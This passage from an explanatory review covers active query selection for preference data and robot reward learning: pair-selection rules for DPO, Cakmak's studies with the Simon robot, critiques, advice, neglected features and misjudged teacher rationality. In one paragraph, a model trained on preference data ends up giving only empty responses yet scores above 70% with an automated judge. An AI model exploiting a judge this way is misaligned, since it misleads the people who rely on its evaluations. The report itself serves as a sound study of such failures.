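Most of these rules select comparisons that would be informative for the reward model. But the language model also learns from each pair as an example of a better and a worse response, and a clear difference may help it learn even if the answer is predictable. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Its DeltaUCB rule estimates the gap optimistically, by adding the uncertainty about both responses to the difference in their predicted rewards. If the predicted rewards are 3 and 0, each give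 or take 0.5, the optimistic gap is 4. The optimistic gap is also 4 if both predicted rewards are 1, each give or take 2. The rule can thus select pairs whose gap is clearly large as well as pairs whose gap is uncertain but might be large.

The tests used responses from 30 open-weight models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with a large language model as the judge. DeltaUCB and a related rule produced better training data than random selection or rules designed only to find the best response. The two rules matched or beat earlier ways of building such datasets while using as little as one sixth of the labelled data.

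The clearest negative result comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026), which compared random selection with an active rule for DPO, again with continual training. The rule first selected the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's responses to those it gave before this training, on prompts that tested harmlessness. Each cell gives random selection first and active selection second, averaged over three runs.

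| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 86% / 79% | 85% / 66% | 69% / 65% |
| Skywork | 77% / 73% | 61% / 62% | 74% / 73% |
| Beaver | 86% / 88% | 60% / 61% | 55% / 76% |
| DeBERTa | 74% / 97% | 98% / 97% | 79% / 97% |

Random selection did better than active selection with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and there was little difference with Skywork. The large gains for active selection came with Beaver and DeBERTa, but the results of random selection with those judges varied widely between runs. High scores from these judges can also be misleading. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the model ended up giving only empty responses, yet its win rate was above 70%. Active selection seemed to prevent some collapses of this kind, mainly in Gemma-2B. Tests of Qwen2.5-7B with judges from the GPT-5 family also showed no consistent advantage for active selection.

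This result is compatible with DeepMind's because the active rule was different. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that chooses prompts by how unpredictable the responses are, without measuring uncertainty about the reward. A request for a poem can produce very different responses even if the developer already knows which poems people would prefer. Choosing prompts this way therefore repeats the mistake of the learner that kept asking for demonstrations from the jail. The researchers offer another explanation, that a modern model's own responses are varied enough for a random pair to teach it nearly as much as a chosen one. They did not test other active rules or models with more than 7 billion parameters.

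Active selection was also slow. Each round of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. When a program supplies the labels, as it did here, a developer could use that time to label more random pairs. The extra computation is easier to justify when a specialist has to supply each label, but only if the rule reliably reduces the number of labels needed, which this one did not.

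## What people can answer well

In most of the experiments described so far, a program answered the questions. It never misinterpreted a question, replied immediately however many it was asked, and made mistakes, if any, at a fixed rate. But a person may not notice a question, may decide it isn't worth answering, or may say "yes" when they mean "usually". A robot that learns from people therefore has to consider when to ask, what kind of answer to ask for, and how far to trust the reply.

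### When to ask

*Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012) describes a pilot study in which most people did not realise the robot was asking them anything. Nine people taught Simon, a humanoid robot, to recognise pictures made of two paper shapes, such as a house or a snowman. With seven of them, Simon requested particular examples by pointing at a shape and lighting its ears in the same colour. Five of the seven did not recognise this as a request. Some thought red ears meant the robot was angry. Simon learned less accurately from these five people than from the two whose robot asked nothing (71% against 80%). The groups are too small to establish that difference, but the pilot shows that an informative question doesn't help if the teacher doesn't recognise it.

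Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, then had Simon ask aloud. Each of 24 people taught it four pictures by arranging shapes and saying whether the result was, for example, a house. Simon could ask them to swap one of the two shapes and label the new picture. It followed a different rule for each of the four pictures:

- It never asked.
- It asked after every label.
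- It asked only if the last label had taught it nothing, or if most of the remaining examples would teach it nothing.
- It asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

The table gives the results from Cakmak's thesis. People rated control from 1 (all theirs) to 7 (all Simon's), and enjoyment from 1 to 7.

| When Simon asked | People who taught the exact concept | Questions answered | Control | Enjoyment |
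|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 of 24 | – | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| After every label | 24 of 24 | 79% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| When teaching stalled | 23 of 24 | 69% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| When invited | 20 of 24 | 66% | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Questions helped teachers cover the possibilities and judge how much Simon knew. Without questions, teachers estimated its accuracy at 88% when it was 78%, so they stopped too early. With questions, they slightly underestimated its accuracy and kept teaching after Simon had finished learning, which is why the lessons took about twenty steps under every rule.

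Asking may not explain the whole gap between the robots that asked questions and the one that never did. Everyone began with the robot that never asked, so they had more practice when they taught the others. They also all taught it the same concept.

Constant questions gave the most reliable results, but some people found them annoying, and one said they "turned my brain off". When people had to choose between the two rules that led to only occasional questions, two thirds preferred the one that let them invite questions. Others found this took more effort, or forgot to do it.

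People answered a smaller share of the questions when Simon asked fewer of them, contrary to what the researchers expected, apparently because more of the occasional questions were pointless. Simon could swap only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask about a picture it already understood to reach a useful one. Such questions made up about 7% of the total when Simon asked constantly and 26% when it asked only after teaching had stalled. In both cases, people answered roughly 85% of the useful questions but fewer than one in five of the pointless ones. They could evidently tell the difference, so if a robot asks poor questions, people may stop answering its good ones too.

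### What to ask for

A robot can request several kinds of answer, which differ in what they reveal and in what they demand of the person.

| Query | Example for the coffee robot | What the answer reveals | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | "Show me how to get past this chair." | A good action at every step | Perform the task |
| Comparison | "This path or that one?" | At most one bit | Watch two paths and weigh them up |
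| Label | "Was that path all right?" | At most one bit | Watch one path |
| Critique | "Which parts of that path were bad?" | A verdict on every step | Watch one path and mark where it goes wrong |
| Feature query | "Does my distance from the laptop matter?" | Whether one feature matters, everywhere | Think about the task in general |
| Advice | "What should I do when someone is in the way?" | Actions to prefer and avoid in many states | Find a rule that fits all those states |

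Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, first looked at what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched two video demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as stacking paper circles like a sandwich, and then asked questions before trying the task themselves. They asked about 41 questions each on average. Of these, 82% were about features, such as whether the top circle had to be green, 14% were about whether an action was right, and only 4% were requests for a demonstration. But people could replay the videos at any time, so they had little reason to request another demonstration.

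Next, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. Simon asked two prepared questions about each skill: label questions for the cereal, demonstration questions for the salt and feature questions for the drink. Thirteen people thought the feature questions were the smartest. Ten found the label questions easiest to answer, although the differences in ease were not statistically significant.

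The time each question took included both Simon's asking and the person's answering. People needed only 3 seconds to answer a label question, but Simon first needed 14 seconds to perform the movement. Feature questions took 10 seconds to ask and 7 to answer, so both kinds took about the same total time. A requested demonstration took about 31 seconds, most of it the person's work. Each kind of question was always paired with the same skill, and no learning algorithm used the answers, so the study measures the burden of the questions on people but not how much the robot would have learned.

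Feature questions are hard for a robot to phrase because a feature may be something like the orientation of its wrist around the x-axis, which is awkward to ask a person about. Simon got round this by holding the bottle at different heights while asking whether it could pour from them. People did something similar when they were learning, handling or pointing at something in 62% of their questions.

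Short answers can also mislead. Nearly everyone gave Simon a plain "yes" or "no", sometimes because they doubted it would understand more. One person said "yes" to a way of pouring and later explained that it would work only with a full box of cereal. A robot that recorded an unconditional yes would spill the cereal, or at least miss the bowl, when the box was half empty. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore recommend that robots learn to interpret replies such as "sometimes".

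If a person only answers "no", the robot cannot tell which part of its movement was wrong. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum have the person divide the robot's path into good and bad stretches. Brown and colleagues point out that people then only have to recognise good behaviour, not produce it, and that they see each action in context.

The robot treats each action in a stretch marked good as if the teacher had demonstrated it. For an action in a stretch marked bad, it uses the probability that a Boltzmann-rational teacher would have done something else. To choose a path to show, it samples rewards from its posterior, plans the best path for each, and picks the one whose critique should change its beliefs most. Planning keeps the paths sensible, as in CRED.

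A robot learns less from a verdict on one action than from a demonstration of the right one. If four actions are equally likely to be the only good one, an error-free demonstration provides 2 bits of information, while a verdict on one of the four provides 0.81 bits on average. But a person can judge many actions at once. In Cui and Niekum's 8 × 8 grids, judging an eight-step path took only about two marks.

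The researchers compared critiques with Lopes and colleagues' rule, which asked for eight separate actions each time. In grids with 48 features, the agent learned more per round with that rule, and critiques caught up slowly. Critiques did better when the researchers measured effort, counting one mark as equal to one demonstrated action. That equivalence is an assumption, because a program did all the marking. It also leaves out the time spent watching the path, which took Simon's teachers longer than answering.

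Advice can apply to even more situations at once. Odom and Natarajan (2016), in *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a learner driver who asks what to do at yellow lights in general, rather than at one junction. The teacher might prefer braking, warn against accelerating and express no preference about steering. The algorithm uses these preferences as constraints when it infers the reward, so that preferred actions should have higher values than avoided ones.

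Their method groups states in which the demonstrator acted similarly, then asks about the group with the highest average uncertainty. This uncertainty combines the entropy of the demonstrated actions with the entropy of the learned policy. Because the method relies on entropy, it has the same weakness as the rule that kept choosing the jail.

The demonstrators in the tests made systematic mistakes in certain states, like a driver who rolls through every stop sign. In a small grid, a sailing task and a traffic-light task, advice about groups of states improved the policy with fewer questions than advice about single states or randomly chosen ones. A real drone also followed its waypoints more reliably with advice than with demonstrations alone.

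These savings depend on how well the states are grouped. Performance fell in both tasks where the researchers deliberately made the groups worse. In the traffic task, about 30% of the states were in a group where most of the others needed a different action. A simulated expert handled mixed groups by recommending the action that was best in most of their states, but a person would first have to understand what the states had in common. "Yellow lights" is an easy category to explain, but when an algorithm groups states because they need similar actions, the result may not match any category people have a name for.

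### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

The user in Merker and colleagues' coffee example can choose between two paths, but may again overlook the distance to the person while thinking about the laptop and the angle of the cup. Their method uses the demonstrations to work out which features need attention, then tells the user about them. It has four steps:

1. Sort the features into three groups: those that the demonstrations handled consistently, relevant ones that they neglected, and irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. The method detects neglect from how much a feature varies across the demonstrations, and uses a language model to judge relevance.
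2. Fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the posterior from the demonstrations. Keep it as it is for the first group, flatten it for the neglected features, and concentrate it near zero for the irrelevant ones.
3. Choose the comparison with the highest information gain under this new prior.
4. Tell the user which features the robot is unsure about, and ask them to focus on those.

Flattening removes a false belief that would otherwise waste questions. Suppose the demonstrations suggest a weight of 0.5 for staying away from the laptop and 0 for staying away from the person, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the user's true weight for the person is also 0.5, the standard method starts five standard deviations from the truth and has to use its first questions to correct the error. In Merker and colleagues' model, the squares of the weights add up to at most 1. With 0.5 for the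 laptop, flattening therefore makes every value from −0.87 to 0.87 equally plausible for the person, and the first answers can move the estimate a long way. The information-gain rule then chooses paths that differ in their distance from the person, because the weight for the person is the uncertain one.

In simulation, a robot arm carried either a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil, and the demonstrations neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Across all twenty combinations of object and neglected features, the new prior improved on the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The maximum improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in just one combination, where the demonstrations neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them, so the averages are a better guide to what a designer should expect.

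The method also beat one that asked about the neglected features but kept the misleading prior, so the robot had to discard that prior as well as ask about the right features. But when the method wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded accurate information. The robot then started with a worse reward and needed extra answers to recover what it had already learned.

Twelve people then tried the coffee task with and without the new prior, and with and without the explanations, answering ten questions for each of two neglected features. The prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload people reported. The two versions with explanations had the best average ranks, but people did not significantly prefer them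 (p = 0.23). A study of twelve people could easily miss a real preference.

The researchers gave everyone the same four objectives and correctly told the robot which feature was neglected. The study therefore shows that people can use the explanations, but it does not show that the robot can work out what to explain. It also does not cover people who form their preferences while answering. Asking them to focus on one feature might change what they prefer.

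People who answered comparisons reported much less physical effort than a separate group who had corrected a robot by moving its arm (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale). But when the researchers left out physical demand, the remaining workload, including mental effort, was 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be chance.

Some participants disliked concentrating on one feature because they wanted to balance it against the others, and ignoring the others can indeed mislead the robot. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for staying away from the laptop and 0.4 for staying away from the person. If the robot asks the user to consider only the person, they will pick the path that stays further from the person even if it carries the coffee straight over the laptop. Repeated answers like this suggest that distance from the person is important,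 but they don't show how much risk to the laptop the user would accept to increase it. If the estimated weight for the person rises to 0.9, the limit on the sum of the squared weights leaves at most 0.44 for the laptop. The robot then gives the person at least twice as much weight as the laptop, instead of two thirds as much.

In simulations where the demonstrations neglected only one feature, the robot with explanations improved quickly over the first few questions and then got worse. In the study with people, explanations still helped after ten questions. One likely reason is that simulated users weighed every feature correctly without help, so an explanation could only narrow the information they gave. Real people may overlook a feature unless someone mentions it. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention again once the robot has learned about the neglected feature, but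 they have not yet tested when to do so.

### Mistaking a careless teacher for a careful one

Even a well-chosen question can mislead a robot that misjudges how reliably people answer. Suppose a user does not mind the coffee robot passing close by, so the near route through the doorway is better by 1. The user finds the controls awkward, so their demonstrations have a β of only 0.5 and they go wide by mistake 38% of the time. But the robot assumes that β is 5.

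If the user's first demonstration happens to go wide, the robot becomes 99.3% sure that they mind. With the right β, it would be only 62% sure. The error also affects what it asks next. Say the robot has an equally open question about the laptop, and can ask for either a demonstration or a comparison between two routes. The user is more careful with comparisons, and the robot correctly assumes a β of 3 for those. The table shows how much information the robot expects from a demonstration and from a comparison.

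| Next question | With the wrong β for demonstrations | With the right β |
|---|---|---|
| Another demonstration at the doorway | 0.04 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Comparison at the doorway | 0.03 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Demonstration near the laptop | 0.94 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Comparison near the laptop | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |

With the right β, the robot would ask for comparisons, first about the laptop and then about the doorway. With the wrong β, it treats the doorway as settled and asks for a demonstration near the laptop, a kind of answer this user gives badly. If it then takes the two demonstrations at face value, it will be almost 99% sure about both places, although a user this careless has only a 39% chance of getting both right.

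Underestimating β is less harmful than overestimating it. If the user's real β is 5 and the robot assumes 0.5, five correct demonstrations at the doorway raise its confidence to only 92%. The robot asks more questions than it needs to, but its belief still shifts toward the correct answer.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in grid worlds. Assuming too high a β led to much worse policies, while assuming too low a β did little damage. They also proved that if the person's choice is worse than the best one by d, the robot's model gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−βd) under the true reward. For the mistaken trip through the doorway, where d = 1, this limit is 0.61 at β = 0.5 and 0.007 at β = 5. The bound explains the asymmetry, because with a high β a single mistake can almost rule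 out the true reward. In Cui and Niekum's experiments, too, the learner could do better by assuming a lower β when 40% of the labels in the critiques were wrong.

The most informative kind of question also depends on β. Ghosal and colleagues found that a demonstration tells the robot more than a comparison when the person is careful, but not when the person is careless. A careful person's demonstration is informative because they select it from every possible path, but someone who chooses almost at random from that set will usually produce a path that reveals little. A comparison limits the choice to two paths that the robot has selected for their difference. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining them with comparisons is therefore not always best.

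To address this, they estimate β separately for each kind of answer. They give people a reward to pursue, such as one that favours certain colours of cell, and find the β that best explains what those people do. In simulation, twenty such answers were enough for a learner to match one that knew the true β.

They also tested the approach with seven people, who gave demonstrations through slippery controls and answered easier comparisons. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but not from comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The study is small, and the researchers designed the controls to produce the kind of difference their method corrects. People may also be more or less careful when pursuing an assigned goal than when expressing their own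 wishes.

A single number, β, cannot describe every kind of error. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who judged a path mostly by its best moment, or who were too optimistic about what would happen. Estimating β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. No reward explained the behaviour of strongly optimistic people well at any β, while many rewards explained the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people almost equally well. A robot could detect the first problem by checking how well its model fits, but not the second.

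### When the true explanation is missing

The robot's list of paths the person could have shown it may include some that were not really available. One of Simon's cereal questions used a good way of pouring that none of the 18 teachers had demonstrated. Cakmak and Thomaz think this was because the robot's arm was hard to guide into that position. A robot that assumed people could show it anything would have concluded that they disliked pouring from that side. Asking for a label avoided the problem, since the robot did the pouring itself. In 2021, Jonnavittula and Losey proposed instead that the robot err towards underestimating what the person could show.

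The list of possible answers can also be too short. Someone who cannot see any difference between two paths but has to pick one will choose more or less at random, and a robot that assumes a high β will treat that choice as strong evidence of a preference. An "I don't know" option prevents this, but the robot still has to interpret the reply. "I can't tell them apart" is little evidence of what the person prefers, while "I don't mind which" is evidence that the difference is unimportant to them. The "about equal" option that Bıyık and colleagues added to comparisons covers only the case where the two paths seem equally good.

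A missing feature is harder to detect because the person's answers may be consistent. Suppose the coffee robot's user does not mind it passing close by, but the near route crosses a pale rug that they want to keep clean. The user chooses the wider route every time. The robot has no feature for rugs, so it wrongly infers that they want more space.

Estimating β can make this worse. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether the user minds, and on whether β is 5 or 0.5. After three wide demonstrations, it is 96% sure that the user minds and 77% sure that they are a careful teacher (β = 5). It has no reason to doubt either conclusion, and because it chooses questions by information gain, it now asks about other things.

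One demonstration at a similar doorway without a rug would change that. The user would take the near route, which the robot had given only a 10% chance. The robot would still put the chance that the user minds at 74%, because it has only two explanations to choose from. But its confidence that the user is careful would drop from 77% to 5%. The user has not become careless, so the sudden drop is a sign that neither explanation fits. Bobu and colleagues treat a low estimate of β as the same kind of warning. The robot could then ask an open question, such as why the user avoided the first doorway, and learn the missing feature from the answer.

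This check works only if the robot sees the second doorway, and its rule for choosing questions gives it little reason to go there. Asking some questions at random is a simple safeguard because it tests beliefs the robot considers settled. Letting the teacher choose some examples has a similar effect. Under the rules that had Simon ask only occasionally, it asked only about three questions per lesson, so people chose most of the examples themselves. A teacher who has stopped thinking because the robot asks constantly is less likely to volunteer an example that reveals the robot's mistake.

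Each random check takes the place of a question about a gap the robot has already identified. If one doorway in four has no rug, five random checks have a 76% chance of including at least one doorway without a rug. Five checks would take up half of a ten-question interview, but a household robot could spread them over several months.
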